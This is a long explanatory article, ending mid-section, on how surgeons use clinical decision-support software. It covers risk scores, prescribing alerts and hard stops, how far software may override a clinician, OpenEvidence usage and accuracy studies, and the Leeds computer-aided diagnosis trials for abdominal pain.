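# Clinical decision-support software and surgeons' use of electronic databases: when the tool's advice should override the clinician

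## What kinds of software advise surgeons and physicians?

Clinical decision-support software gives a clinician information or advice about a particular patient or clinical question. It includes searchable medical references, calculators that estimate a patient's chance of complications, warnings that appear while a doctor is prescribing, programs that analyse scans, and AI assistants that answer questions in ordinary language. A surgeon can encounter most of these during a single patient's admission. Most leave the decision with the clinician, but some can hold an order until a second person releases it, and a few start or adjust treatment themselves.

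### One patient with suspected appendicitis

A hypothetical 62-year-old man who takes the blood thinner warfarin for an irregular heartbeat comes to the emergency department after a day of pain in his lower right abdomen. The surgeon on call suspects appendicitis.

A surgeon might begin with a risk calculator, a statistical tool that turns a patient's characteristics into a probability of some outcome. A simple example is the Appendicitis Inflammatory Response (AIR) score. It combines seven findings, such as vomiting, temperature and blood markers of inflammation, into a total of up to 12 points, according to *Diagnostic accuracy of the appendicitis inflammatory response (AIR) score for acute appendicitis*, a review of how the score performs in pregnancy. A total of 0 to 4 suggests observation, 5 to 8 suggests more tests, and 9 to 12 suggests prompt surgical evaluation. The score's usefulness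 depends a good deal on the patient. In pregnant women, the review cites a specificity of 36.6% to 41.5% against MRI, so about six in ten of those without appendicitis still got a positive score.

The man scores 7. The World Society of Emergency Surgery suggested prompt imaging for patients in that middle range in the 2020 edition of its guidelines, *Diagnosis and treatment of acute appendicitis*, so he goes for a CT scan. Podda, Ceresoli and colleagues (2026) concluded in the newer edition, *Diagnosis and Treatment of Acute Appendicitis*, that surgery for uncomplicated appendicitis can safely wait up to 24 hours, so there is time for the scan.

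Diagnostic AI may process a scan before a radiologist opens it. In January 2026 the FDA, the US regulator of drugs and medical devices, cleared BriefCase-Triage, a program that flags eleven suspected findings on CT, including appendicitis. It is meant to move urgent scans up the queue. Its preview images carry the caption "Not for diagnostic use, for prioritization only", and a clinician who receives a flag must still view the full scan. US law requires FDA clearance for only some decision-support software.

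Suppose the radiologist confirms appendicitis without perforation. The patient takes warfarin, and the rules for managing blood thinners around surgery are easy to half-remember, so the surgeon turns to a reference database, a searchable collection of medical knowledge that clinicians consult on request. Examples are UpToDate and OpenEvidence, the second of which writes its answers with AI. She would find that urgent surgery in someone on warfarin requires reversing the drug with vitamin K, clotting factor concentrate, or plasma, according to the guidance summarised in *Perioperative Risk* (2025). For a planned operation in a patient on one of the newer blood thinners, she would instead need a timetable for stopping and restarting the drug. *Anticoagulation Stewardship Program in the DOAC Era* (2026) provides one. If the operation has a low or moderate bleeding risk, the patient stops the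 drug one to two days before and restarts it about 24 hours after. If the bleeding risk is high, the patient stops three to four days before and restarts after 48 to 72 hours.

The surgeon can use a second risk calculator to explain the risks of an operation to the patient. The American College of Surgeons built it from the records of its quality programme, ACS NSQIP, and it estimates the chance of death and of various complications after a given operation. The college warns on the same page that factors the calculator leaves out may raise or lower the true risk. ACS NSQIP's *Risk Calculator Frequently Asked Questions* adds that the estimates cover only the first 30 days after surgery, because hospitals report complications only for that period. If the surgeon thinks the entry form has missed something serious, she can raise all the predicted risks by one or two standard deviations, but she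 cannot lower them.

She then orders antibiotics. Sinai Health's *Acute Appendicitis* guidance calls for one dose each of cefazolin and metronidazole before the operation, and the metronidazole triggers a prescribing alert. In two Riyadh hospitals described in *Retrospective descriptive assessment of clinical decision support medication-related alerts*, software generates alerts by matching the patient's record and medication list to stored rules. Some of these rules came with the ordering system, and the hospitals' pharmacists tailored others. The metronidazole rule has a good pharmacological basis. *Warfarin and Antibiotics* (Vega, Smith and colleagues, 2023) lists metronidazole among the antibiotics that strengthen warfarin's effect and cites one study in which 4.9% of patients on both drugs reached an INR above 6. The INR measures how slowly blood clots, and the usual target on warfarin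 is 2 to 3.

Even if the alert is correct, the surgeon may have good reason to keep her order, because she is giving a single dose and is about to reverse the warfarin anyway. If the appendix had perforated, the same alert would deserve more weight, because the UCSF pathway for perforated appendicitis prescribes four days of antibiotics, starting with ceftriaxone and metronidazole, and Vega and colleagues report that ceftriaxone also raises the INR.

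She could also put the whole case to a large language model (LLM), an AI system that is trained on text and answers questions in ordinary language. Unlike the calculator, which takes a fixed list of inputs and returns a number, an LLM accepts whatever she types and may return a complete plan, including advice on points she never raised.

Surgeons can also use software in the operating room. *Toward Autonomous Clinics* (2026), a review of clinical robotics, describes a range from systems that display information to systems that execute defined actions under safety constraints. In an appendectomy, a program at the display end of that range might mark structures on the camera image while the surgeon does all the cutting.

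### A ladder of authority

These tools differ more in how they can affect a clinician's decision than in their technology. The table orders them by how much a clinician must do to choose a different course. The examples in the last two rows are hypothetical additions to the same case.

| Rung | What the software does | What the clinician must do to go another way | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consulted on request | Answers a question | Nothing | Looking up how to reverse warfarin |
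| Unsolicited advice | Displays a flag or message | Nothing, or acknowledge it | Appendicitis flag on the CT scan |
| Soft stop | Interrupts an order with a warning | Dismiss the warning, sometimes with a reason | Metronidazole and warfarin alert |
| Hard stop | Prevents the order | Get someone else to release it | The same alert, set to block until a pharmacist agrees |
| Acting unless vetoed | Announces an action, then carries it out | Cancel in time | Repeat INR test that goes ahead unless the surgeon cancels it |
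| Acting alone | Starts and continues an action | Notice and intervene | Automatic adjustment of an insulin infusion |

AMIA's *Efficacy and Unintended Consequences of Hard-stop Alerts in Electronic Health Record Systems* (2020) reports that 6% to 8% of clinicians' orders generate an alert, enough for people to stop reading them. Hospitals responded by ranking alerts by importance and demanding more of the clinician for the serious ones. A 2018 paper of the same title by Powers, Shiffman and colleagues defines a hard stop as an alert that either prevents an action altogether or allows it only when a third party overrides the block. It describes hard stops as increasingly common but sometimes problematic.

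Authors agree less about what counts as a soft stop. *Clinical Decision Support System Used in Spinal Disorders* (2024), a review that includes alerts on unnecessary spinal imaging, uses the term for alerts that make the physician give a reason, and classes alerts that need only acknowledgement as passive. *Health Information Technology in Healthcare Quality and Patient Safety* (2018) counts a warning as a soft stop even if the physician can clear it with one click. Two studies of "soft stops" may therefore have tested alerts that take different amounts of effort to get past.

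The fullest definitions of the most autonomous software come from billing. *CPT Appendix S*, which the American Medical Association's coding panel revised in May 2026, classifies software for the codes that US doctors use to report their services. It uses "autonomous" only for software that reaches clinically meaningful interpretations without a physician's concurrent involvement, and divides this software into levels. At Level I, a physician must still accept or reject the recommendation. At Level II, the software must allow a reasonable opportunity to cancel the impending action. At Level III, the action starts automatically and continues unless a physician intervenes.

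"Autonomous" thus covers some software that cannot act. *Developing current procedural terminology codes that describe the work performed by machines* (Frank, Jarrin and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of retinal imaging software that examines the eyes of people with diabetes and reports a result that needs no physician's interpretation, but does not treat them. None of the AMA's categories describes software that blocks an order, although such a hard stop constrains a surgeon far more than a Level I recommendation does.

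How strongly a tool constrains the clinician depends on how it is set up as well as on the product. A hospital can run the same drug-interaction rule as a passive message, a soft stop or a hard stop by changing a setting. Clinicians' habits can also give a tool more control over decisions, even if its settings stay the same. Janhonen, Saadeh and colleagues (2025) distinguish decision support from "decision substitution", in which a product sold as advice in practice makes the decision because busy clinicians adopt its output with little or no assessment of their own. They argue that this happens whenever an algorithm is too opaque for anyone to check its recommendation in the time available.

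### Two meanings of "override"

Clinician override means the clinician sets aside the software's advice or warning. Research on prescribing alerts uses the word this way. For example, in *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians’ Responses With a Medication-Related Clinical Decision Support*, an overridden alert is one the physician did not accept. Software override means the software's answer takes effect against the clinician's first judgement, because a rule requires it, the software blocks the clinician's choice, or the software acts on its own.

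A surgeon who reads the metronidazole warning and picks another drug has changed her own mind and has not been overridden. The software overrides her if it blocks the order, even if a pharmacist releases it ten minutes later. A written policy can have the same effect without a block in the software. For example, a hospital that forbids CT scans for everyone in the lowest AIR band makes the score binding on its surgeons, though the calculator only adds up points.

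### Four outcomes and two rates

Whether the software should have that authority depends partly on how clinicians respond to advice they are free to refuse. If the clinician and the tool disagree at first and one of them is right, there are four possible outcomes.

| | Clinician follows the advice | Clinician rejects the advice |
|---|---|---|
| **Advice is right** | Mistake corrected | Mistake kept |
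| **Advice is wrong** | Mistake introduced | Mistake avoided |

Each row of the table yields a rate. The adoption rate for correct advice covers the cases in which the clinician was first wrong and the tool right:

$$\text{adoption rate} = \frac{\text{mistakes corrected}}{\text{mistakes corrected} + \text{mistakes kept}}$$

If a surgeon at first misses appendicitis in 20 patients whom the tool correctly flags, then corrects her diagnosis in 15 of them, her adoption rate is 15/20, or 75%.

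The resistance rate to wrong advice covers the cases in which the clinician was first right and the tool wrong:

$$\text{resistance rate} = \frac{\text{mistakes avoided}}{\text{mistakes avoided} + \text{mistakes introduced}}$$

If the tool wrongly contradicts her about 10 other patients and she keeps her answer for 6 of them, her resistance rate is 60%.

Researchers who study how people use AI compute the same fractions under other names. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) calls them relative AI-reliance and relative self-reliance, and *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (2024) applies them to advice from LLMs. The 2024 paper also notes that numerical advice can be wrong and still worth taking. If the true risk of a complication is 12%, a surgeon who estimates it at 2% gets closer by accepting a calculator's figure of 8%.

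Many studies report only overall accuracy, the share of final answers that were correct. This can hide how often clinicians accept good corrections and how often they give up right answers. Suppose two surgeons each judge whether the same 100 patients have appendicitis, first alone and then with a tool. Alone, each surgeon is right in 70 cases. The tool agrees with 60 of those right answers and with 10 wrong ones. In another 20 cases the surgeon is wrong and the tool is right, and in the remaining 10 the surgeon is right and the tool is wrong. Surgeon A always follows the tool and gets 60 + 20 = 80 correct. Surgeon B accepts only half of the good corrections but never gives up a right answer, and gets 60 + 10 + 10 = 80 correct.

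If the hospital now uses the tool on patients it suits badly, the surgeons are still right about 70 patients without the tool. The tool gives the same answer for 50 of those patients and a wrong answer for the other 20. It gives the right answer for only 10 of the patients the surgeons get wrong.

| | Adoption rate | Resistance rate | Accuracy, good tool | Accuracy, poor tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
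| Surgeon A | 100% | 0% | 80% | 60% |
| Surgeon B | 50% | 100% | 80% | 75% |

Surgeon A now does worse than with no tool at all, which the first accuracy figure did not predict. Measuring how often surgeons agree with the software would be even more misleading, since Surgeon A ranks highest on agreement in both settings. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) criticizes agreement as a measure because it leaves out whether people were right before they received the advice and how the advice changed what they did.

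Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without adequate checking, even when it is wrong. AHRQ, the US federal agency for research on healthcare quality, says that time pressure and high workload make it worse. Automation bias would lower the resistance rate, but that rate can also be low because clinicians check carefully and still find bad advice convincing. Algorithm aversion is the tendency to reject a machine's advice even when it is known to be more accurate than one's own judgement, and it would lower the adoption rate. Deskilling is the loss of unaided ability through regular reliance on a tool. It would make the clinician's first answers worse, which neither rate would reveal.

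### What a vignette study can show

Calculating either rate requires a record of what the clinician thought before seeing the advice, and hospital notes seldom contain one. Researchers therefore often use vignette studies, experiments in which clinicians judge written or recorded cases instead of treating patients. The researchers know the right answer and can include wrong advice without endangering anyone. They can also give the same case to a hundred doctors while changing only the advice or how a screen presents it, so a well-run study can show that the advice caused people to change their answers.

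A vignette study has no real patients, so it cannot show whether they fared better or worse. Participants also cannot re-examine the abdomen two hours later or call a colleague, and either step might catch a mistake on a real ward. The study can therefore overstate how often clinicians follow wrong advice. It can also understate it. AHRQ notes that people monitor a system less carefully when it rarely fails, so a clinician who meets several planted errors in an hour may be more alert than one whose software has been right for months. Vignette studies are therefore better at comparing two ways of giving advice than at predicting how often an on-call surgeon will follow wrong advice. A single session also provides little evidence about deskilling, which would take far longer to develop.

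## What do surgeons and physicians look up, and does it change care?

The fullest record of what clinicians look up comes from OpenEvidence, a reference database that uses AI to write its answers. In October 2026, *JAMA* published an analysis of 271 million queries that 952,008 US clinicians sent to it between January 2024 and June 2026. The first author, Vishal Patel, is a clinical fellow in surgery at Brigham and Women's Hospital. According to TechTarget's *AI-based clinical intelligence is all the rage. But who is using it?*, three of the co-authors work for OpenEvidence, which supplied the data but did not fund the study. The JAMA Network also licenses its articles to the platform, according to *OpenEvidence*, a summary of the study by a Swiss physician (Jeannot, 2026). These ties would be more worrying in a test of accuracy, but the study counted and sorted queries and did not assess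 the answers.

### Who asks, and about what

OpenEvidence grew from 355 monthly active users in January 2024 to 703,265 in June 2026, and the average active user's monthly queries rose from 18 to 39.5. These figures imply about 28 million queries in June 2026, a tenth of the total for the thirty months. The share of clinicians who returned the month after using it rose from about 70% in early 2024 to 90% in 2026. Growth has continued since the study ended, with more than 42 million queries in September, according to Exame's *OpenEvidence* (2026).

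Less experienced clinicians used the tool most. Those with under ten years in practice sent 43.4 queries a month each, compared with 29.9 for those with twenty years or more, and physicians within a decade of finishing medical school sent 61.8% of physicians' queries. Among specialties, oncologists and haematologists used it most, followed by internists and family doctors. Ophthalmologists, radiologists and orthopaedic surgeons used it less.

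In a press release announcing an agreement with OpenEvidence, the American College of Surgeons (2026) said that most US surgeons use the platform, but gave no figure. The claim could be true even though the procedural specialties use the platform less, since a surgeon who asks two questions a month still counts as a user.

The researchers had an LLM sort a sample of 38.8 million queries by purpose and topic. Clinical decisions accounted for 51.9% of physicians' queries, including 33.1% about treatment and management and 13.9% about diagnosis. TechTarget describes the 51.9% as the share of physicians who said they used the platform for clinical decisions, but Harvard Medical School's *First Large-Scale Study Shows How Doctors Use AI in Medicine* describes it as a share of queries. Harvard's account fits the method, because the researchers sorted queries and did not survey physicians.

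The treatment questions included how to choose a drug, adjust its dose, check its safety and deal with complications, according to Arab48's *دراسة أميركية تكشف اتساع استخدام الذكاء الاصطناعي بين الأطباء* (2026). Mint's *OpenEvidence becomes go-to AI assistant for nearly 65% of US doctors* repeats examples that physicians gave NBC News in interviews. One physician wanted to know whether a patient's dangerously low potassium was a normal side effect of a medicine. Another checked that a suspected spinal fracture needed a CT scan and not an X-ray.

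Jeannot sees a mismatch between published tests of medical AI, most of which concern diagnosis or exam questions, and what physicians ask, which is about treatment more than twice as often as diagnosis. A good exam score is therefore weak evidence that a tool answers treatment questions well.

### Questions from outside the surgeon's field

About 70% of surgeons' queries were about non-surgical topics, and 73% of anaesthesiologists' queries were about topics outside anaesthesiology. Across specialties, the share outside the physician's own field ranged from 35% in oncology and haematology to 88% in emergency medicine. Physicians mostly searched for studies and guidelines within their own field, and for information about diseases and drugs outside it.

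The surgeon with the appendicitis patient fits this pattern. She knew how to take out an appendix and looked up how to reverse warfarin.

Her example also shows why the 70% may be inflated. Managing a blood thinner before an operation is part of surgical care, but a program that sorts questions by topic could reasonably file it under haematology. The figure for emergency physicians is probably inflated in the same way, because their ordinary work includes heart attacks, strokes and asthma. The 70% suggests that surgeons use the tool mainly for the parts of a patient's care that their operative training covers least, but it does not show that most of their queries concern problems they should have passed to someone else.

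Jeannot worries that clinicians consult the tool most where they are least able to check it, which makes automation bias more likely. That is plausible, but a surgeon's first answer is also more likely to be wrong outside her own field, so the tool has more mistakes to correct. She has little basis for disagreeing with it there, so her adoption rate for correct advice might be high and her resistance rate to wrong advice low. Whether patients gain on balance depends on how often the tool is right about those topics and on what she would have done without it, such as guessing or phoning a haematologist.

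Under an agreement with the American College of Surgeons announced on 1 December 2026, OpenEvidence will also draw on and link to the college's own material, including guidelines on trauma in older patients and on brain injury, standards for cancer care, and checklists for preparing patients for surgery. This material should help more with surgical questions than with medical ones, such as those about a patient's potassium, though the checklists may cover some of the medical problems that come up before an operation.

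### Does looking something up change what happens?

Researchers were studying what clinicians look up in reference databases, and whether it changes care, long before LLMs could write the answers. They studied UpToDate most, whose traditional articles are written and edited by physicians.

In *Utility of the electronic information resource UpToDate for clinical decision-making at bedside rounds* (Phua et al., 2012), doctors at a Singapore teaching hospital searched UpToDate whenever a question came up on a ward round. They made 157 searches, which took a median of three minutes. The search led them to change a test, diagnosis or treatment in 37% of cases, confirmed what they already knew or planned in 38%, and had no effect in 25%. The study covered medical wards and an intensive care unit, so the proportions may differ in surgery. It also had no comparison group, and the changes may not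 have improved care.

Other researchers compared hospitals to look for an effect on patients. Isaac, Zheng and Jha (2012), in *Use of UpToDate and outcomes in US hospitals*, found that Medicare patients stayed an average of 5.6 days in hospitals that had UpToDate and 5.7 days in those that did not. Mortality was also slightly lower in the hospitals with UpToDate for three of the six conditions they examined. In 2008, Bonis, who worked for UpToDate, and colleagues had also reported shorter stays in such hospitals.

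A difference of a tenth of a day, about two and a half hours, would be worth having if the database caused it, but these comparisons cannot show that it did. Hospitals choose whether to subscribe, and those that do may also have more nurses, better records or managers who care more about quality. Researchers can adjust only for the differences they have measured, such as hospital size. They also knew which hospitals subscribed, but not whether the doctor treating a given patient ever used the database.

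Isaac and colleagues found the association mainly in smaller, non-teaching hospitals. Perhaps looking things up helps more where there are fewer specialists to ask. But small hospitals that buy UpToDate may be better run than other small hospitals, which would explain the data equally well. Giving access to randomly chosen hospitals or doctors would show which explanation is right.

There is less evidence of this kind for OpenEvidence. Realtid's *AI-tjänst för läkare exploderar i USA* describes a Mayo Clinic study of five patient cases, in which the platform gave accurate, evidence-based recommendations but had a more limited effect on treatment decisions. Avvenire's *Tutte i nodi di OpenEvidence* (2026) notes that Mayo is also an investor in the company. Five cases are far too few to estimate how often the tool changes a plan, but the result resembles the one from Singapore, where many searches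 left the doctor's plan unchanged. Confirmation can still help a doctor who was unsure, but it doesn't change the patient's treatment.

### How good are the answers?

If clinicians do act on what they read, its accuracy matters a great deal. Researchers from NYU Langone Health and the University of Texas at Austin compared two clinical tools, OpenEvidence and UpToDate Expert AI, with three general-purpose LLMs in a study published in *Nature Medicine* in June 2026. They used 500 questions from MedQA, a set modelled on the US medical licensing exam, and 500 items from HealthBench, which tests how well answers match expert clinicians' judgement. TechTarget's *General-purpose AI beats out specialized clinical AI in some assessments* gives the scores.

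| System | MedQA accuracy | HealthBench score (out of 100) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 97.4% | 79.3 |
| GPT-5.2 | 94.2% | 88 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.2% | 77 |
| OpenEvidence | 89.6% | 62.6 |
| UpToDate Expert AI | 88.4% | 61.3 |

Claude and OpenEvidence differed by three questions out of 500 on MedQA. The gaps on HealthBench were much larger, but a panel of three AI models graded those answers. According to Spichak in *Generalist Versus Specialist*, the paper's peer reviewers also pointed out that general models may have been trained on the answers to both sets of questions.

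The researchers responded by adding a third test, which used 100 questions that physicians had actually asked an LLM. Three physicians from a group of twelve judged each answer for correctness, clarity, completeness and safety, without knowing which system had written it. The general models again did best, and the clinical tools did about as well as the AI summary at the top of a Google search. Two outside researchers whom Spichak interviewed, Adam Rodman and Marzyeh Ghassemi, found this the most compelling part of the study. Ghassemi added that a general model's fluent, conversational style would help it in such a ranking.

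Both companies objected. OpenEvidence demanded a retraction and alleged an undisclosed conflict of interest. It said that the researchers had asked for access to its system to power an in-house product, and that the paper appeared after the company declined. Eric Oermann, who led the research, said the team stood by the results and had disclosed its interests as the journal and institution required. UpToDate objected that the sample was small and that outsiders could not reproduce the study, since the researchers had released their grading rubric and some sample questions but not the full set.

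A preprint soon reported the opposite result. Feng, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries*, took 620 questions that physicians had asked OpenEvidence and gave them to OpenEvidence and three general models. Practising physicians then compared pairs of unlabelled answers to questions in their own specialty. They preferred OpenEvidence on all five measures, including accuracy. Against GPT-5.5, they judged OpenEvidence more accurate in 45.0% of comparisons and less accurate in 14.7%, and saw no difference in the remaining 40% or so.

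OpenEvidence ran the survey and collected the data under a plan agreed with the researchers, who have no affiliation with it. Patel and Anupam Jena, the corresponding author of the *JAMA* study, are co-authors. OpenEvidence emailed 12,000 physicians, and 149 (1.2%) completed the evaluation. About half of them already had OpenEvidence accounts, and the platform's lead was smaller among those who did not.

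The general models did better on the *Nature Medicine* study's real questions, which came from a hospital's version of ChatGPT, while OpenEvidence did better on Feng and colleagues' real questions, which came from OpenEvidence. Clinicians may well ask the two tools different kinds of questions, so each could be better at the kind it usually gets.

That cannot be the whole explanation, because both teams also used HealthBench and still disagreed. OpenEvidence scored far below the general models when AI graded the answers, but came out ahead of them when physicians chose between pairs of answers. The two teams tested different versions of most of the systems, and Feng and colleagues used only 187 HealthBench questions, but the choice of judge probably mattered too. When Feng and colleagues had LLMs repeat the physicians' comparisons, GPT-5.5 markedly favored its own answers. The physicians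 were also biased, tending to rate longer answers as more accurate, and GPT-5.5's answer was the shorter one in 83.4% of its comparisons.

A physician's preference for one answer over another may reveal little about which is correct. One question in Feng and colleagues' rating exercise was which blood tests a patient needs each year after bariatric surgery. According to one answer, the guidelines of the American Society for Metabolic and Bariatric Surgery call for tests every three months in the first year, every six months in the second and annually after that. The other cites the same society but gives a schedule of every three to six months in the first year and annually after that. A patient in her second year would have two rounds of tests under the first answer and one under the second. A physician could prefer either answer without opening the guideline, and the median comparison took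 127 seconds.

Other tests have not produced a consistent ranking either. *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) compared ten systems and ranked OpenEvidence first on real-world scenarios but seventh on standardized ones. In *OpenEvidence Errs on the Safe Side in a Structured Test*, Jia, Omar and colleagues (2026) tested how well OpenEvidence judges how urgently a patient needs care. They used 60 written cases from a benchmark on which ChatGPT Health, a consumer product, had underestimated the urgency of 51.6% of true emergencies. OpenEvidence tended to err towards caution, which is the better kind of error in an emergency, though too much caution sends people to hospital who don't need to be there.

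These results are a poor basis for picking a winner because they depend heavily on who asked the questions and who judged the answers, and the products keep changing. Feng and colleagues tested OpenEvidence as it stood on 15 June 2026 and could give no version number, so a hospital can't easily tell how closely the system it uses today resembles the one they tested. Comparisons also don't show surgeons whether a tool that beats its rivals on most questions gives a dangerous dose on a few.

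When physicians in NOHARM, a study by researchers from Stanford and Harvard, could use any tool they liked, they used OpenEvidence in 22.3% of their responses and all other outside AI chatbots combined in 19.8%, according to an OpenEvidence press release (2026). Those figures don't measure accuracy. Rodman told Spichak that he uses OpenEvidence for simple lookups, such as a drug dose, and takes tricky cases to a general model for a second opinion. Joel Selanikio, a paediatrician who prefers OpenEvidence's answers to those of general models, said it would be "crazy" to follow every recommendation for every patient.

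### From a separate app to the patient's record

Many hospitals found that their doctors were using OpenEvidence before anyone had decided whether they should. Nicholas Gavin, an emergency physician at Mount Sinai in New York, was working a night shift in 2025 when a patient came in with puzzling symptoms, and within seconds a resident and two medical students were consulting the app. Gavin soon learned that a third of the hospital system's 9,000 doctors already used it regularly, according to a *New York Times* story carried by the Miami Herald. In March 2026, Mount Sinai announced that it would add the tool to its electronic health record for doctors, nurses and pharmacists.

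*OpenEvidence rolls out free EHR integration for US hospitals* (Hughes, 2026) reports that the company offered the same integration free to every US hospital in December 2026. The company can afford this because its income comes mainly from advertising to clinicians, which Realtid expects to bring in $400 million to $500 million in 2026. None of these studies shows that advertising alters the answers, but none was designed to test for it.

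Integration with the health record lets the software use the patient's own data, such as a blood pressure trend over several years (Pennic, 2026, *OpenEvidence Expands Enterprise Deployment and EHR Integration to Every U.S. Health System*). By the company's count, more than 60% of queries at Cedars-Sinai in Los Angeles drew on the patient's record six months after launch. The tool stays on the lowest rung of the ladder of authority because it still answers only when someone asks. Its answers become more specific to the patient, but errors in the record can now affect them. For example, if the medication list still includes a blood thinner that the patient stopped last month, the answer may assume the patient is taking it, even if the surgeon never mentioned the drug.

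Access to the record could also help researchers with the question the *JAMA* study left open. When a surgeon asks when to restart a patient's blood thinner after a bowel operation, the query log records her question and the answer, but not whether the answer was right for this patient, whether she followed it, or whether the patient later bled or had a stroke. A hospital with an integrated tool could match the query to the order she wrote next and to any complication in the following month, but it would still need a record of what she had planned before she asked.

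Even with a complete record, it could be misleading to compare patients whose doctors looked something up with patients whose doctors didn't. Doctors look things up when a case is difficult or unfamiliar, so the patients they ask about may do worse even if every answer helps, and a hospital could conclude that a useful tool was harming people. It could avoid this by introducing the tool on randomly chosen wards first and comparing all the patients on those wards with all the patients on the rest, whether or not anyone had looked something up about them.

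## What happened when surgeons were given a computer's diagnosis or risk estimate?

Surgeons in Leeds began testing a diagnostic computer program on emergency patients in 1971. By 1986 they and their collaborators had studied more than 17,000 people with acute abdominal pain and recorded what happened to them. No one has yet done a comparable study of OpenEvidence. The program was far more accurate in the first trial than in later ones, but care improved even when its answers were mediocre, so something other than the answers may have helped most.

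### How the Leeds program reached a diagnosis

F. T. de Dombal, a surgeon at the General Infirmary at Leeds, and his colleagues chose acute abdominal pain because it is common, has fairly few likely causes, and often leads to an operation that reveals the correct diagnosis. Their program covered appendicitis, gallbladder inflammation, bowel obstruction, pancreatitis, perforated ulcer, diverticular disease and "non-specific abdominal pain", a label for pain that has no identifiable cause and usually settles without treatment. About half the patients had non-specific pain.

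A doctor recorded the patient's symptoms and signs on a form. The computer compared them with the records of earlier patients and printed a probability for each disease. It used Bayes' theorem, which combines how common a disease is with how often people who have it show each finding:

$$P(D \mid f_1,\dots,f_n) = \frac{P(D)\,P(f_1 \mid D)\cdots P(f_n \mid D)}{\sum_{k} P(D_k)\,P(f_1 \mid D_k)\cdots P(f_n \mid D_k)}$$

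Here $P(D)$ is the share of past patients who had disease $D$, and $P(f_1 \mid D)$ is the share of patients with that disease who had the first finding. The bottom of the fraction adds up the same product for every disease on the list.

Suppose only two diseases are possible, and 36 of every 100 past patients had appendicitis and 64 had non-specific pain, roughly the ratio the Leeds surgeons saw. A new patient's pain has moved to the lower right of the abdomen, and it gets worse when the surgeon presses and then lets go (rebound tenderness). The frequencies of these findings are invented for the example.

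| | Appendicitis | Non-specific pain |
|---|---|---|
| Share of past patients | 0.36 | 0.64 |
| Pain moved to the lower right | 0.60 | 0.15 |
| Rebound tenderness | 0.70 | 0.20 |
| Product of the three | 0.1512 | 0.0192 |

The probability of appendicitis is 0.1512 / (0.1512 + 0.0192), or 89%.

The calculated probability depends on where the past patients came from. In a hospital where only 10 of every 100 such patients have appendicitis, the same two findings give a probability of 61%. A program using the Leeds figures there would give 89%.

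The formula also assumes that, among people with the same disease, having one finding doesn't make another more or less likely. Suppose the patient also tenses the abdominal muscles when touched, which happens in 65% of appendicitis cases and 20% of other cases. The program would raise its estimate to 96%. But if nearly everyone with rebound tenderness also tenses up, this third finding adds almost no information, and the estimate should stay near 89%.

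### The first trial

The first trial, which de Dombal's team published in 1972, compared the program's diagnoses with the surgeons' in 304 patients. The researchers entered the findings that the registrar, a mid-grade surgeon, had recorded on first seeing the patient. They withheld the computer's diagnosis from the treating team so that it could not influence care, and later checked all the diagnoses, including the computer's, against the final one.

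| Who made the diagnosis | Correct |
|---|---|
| House surgeon (the most junior doctor) | 72.2% |
| Registrar | 77.0% |
| Most senior clinician to see the patient | 79.6% |
| Computer | 91.8% |

The comparison put the computer at a disadvantage in some ways. Senior surgeons often saw the patient hours later, when the signs had become clearer. The researchers also counted the computer as wrong for eight patients whose conditions were not on the program's list, and for two for whom the doctors could not agree on what findings to enter.

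Counting correct diagnoses treats all mistakes as equal, but missing appendicitis is usually worse than removing a healthy appendix. A surgeon might therefore reasonably call a doubtful case appendicitis. That could explain why the senior surgeons diagnosed appendicitis in 27 patients who had non-specific pain, while the computer did so in only six. But the surgeons also recognised fewer of the 85 true cases, 75 against the computer's 84. Caution would have led them to catch more of these cases, so it can't explain the whole gap.

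The computer might have been more accurate than the surgeons because it had better figures or because it combined them better. Leaper, Horrocks and colleagues (1972) tested these explanations in *Computer-Assisted Diagnosis of Abdominal Pain using "Estimates" Provided by Clinicians*. They ran the program on 472 patients, once with data from 600 real patients and once with probabilities estimated by six clinicians. It was more accurate with the real data. The calculation was the same both times, so part of the surgeons' difficulty came from wrong beliefs about how often each finding occurs. If a surgeon thinks 90% of people with appendicitis have a sign that only 60% have, a computer that uses her estimate will repeat her mistake.

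### Why did care improve?

The trial had enrolled 552 patients when it closed in August 1972. de Dombal, Leaper and Horrocks reported in 1974 that the computer's diagnosis was right in 91.5% of them and the senior clinician's in 81.2%. Surgeons also improved during the trial. The share of diseased appendices that perforated before the operation fell from 36% to 4%, and surgeons did far fewer operations that found nothing wrong. Both figures moved back towards their old levels after the trial ended.

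The perforation figures must come from small groups. The first 304 patients included 85 with appendicitis, about eight a month. In a group of 25, a rate of 36% would be nine patients and 4% would be one. Still, the return towards earlier levels makes it less likely that the surgeons' growing experience alone explains the change.

The surgeons can't have improved by following the computer's advice either, at least in the first eleven months, because the researchers withheld it until it was too late to affect the patient's care. But the researchers did regularly tell the surgeons how often their own diagnoses and the computer's had been right. The surgeons also had to collect the same findings from every patient, and de Dombal and colleagues suggested that this discipline and the feedback both helped.

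Wilson, Horrocks and colleagues (1975), in *Simplified computer-aided diagnosis of acute abdominal pain*, saw the same pattern with staff new to the system. The clinicians' own accuracy rose from 73% to 84% in the first five months and fell back when the researchers withdrew the computer's feedback. This second reversal strengthens the evidence, but neither case shows how much of the surgeons' improvement came from the feedback and how much from being watched by colleagues who were recording their accuracy.

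In the largest study, *Computer aided diagnosis of acute abdominal pain* (1986), Adams, Chan and colleagues tried to separate the causes. They installed the program on small computers, such as the Commodore PET, in eight British centres, and more than 250 doctors took part. They compared 4,075 patients seen before the installation with 12,662 seen afterwards.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| First doctor's diagnosis correct | 45.6% | 65.3% |
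| Team's diagnosis correct after tests and consultation | 57.9% | 74.2% |
| First doctor missed a need for emergency surgery | 6.3% | 2.7% |
| Appendix already perforated, among patients with appendicitis | 23.7% | 11.5% |
| Deaths | 1.20% | 0.92% |

The fall in deaths could easily be chance (p = 0.34), but the other changes are too large to be chance. Surgeons don't seem to have lowered the perforation rate just by removing many more mildly inflamed appendices that would never have perforated, because inflamed appendices made up about 12% of cases before the program arrived and 13% afterwards. The study's weakness is that it compared two periods, so its results also include the effects of anything else that changed in those hospitals over the same years.

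In four of the centres, the researchers divided 112 doctors into groups to find out which part of the package mattered. All the groups used a structured form listing the questions to ask and the signs to look for. Some also used the computer, some received feedback on their performance, and some had both.

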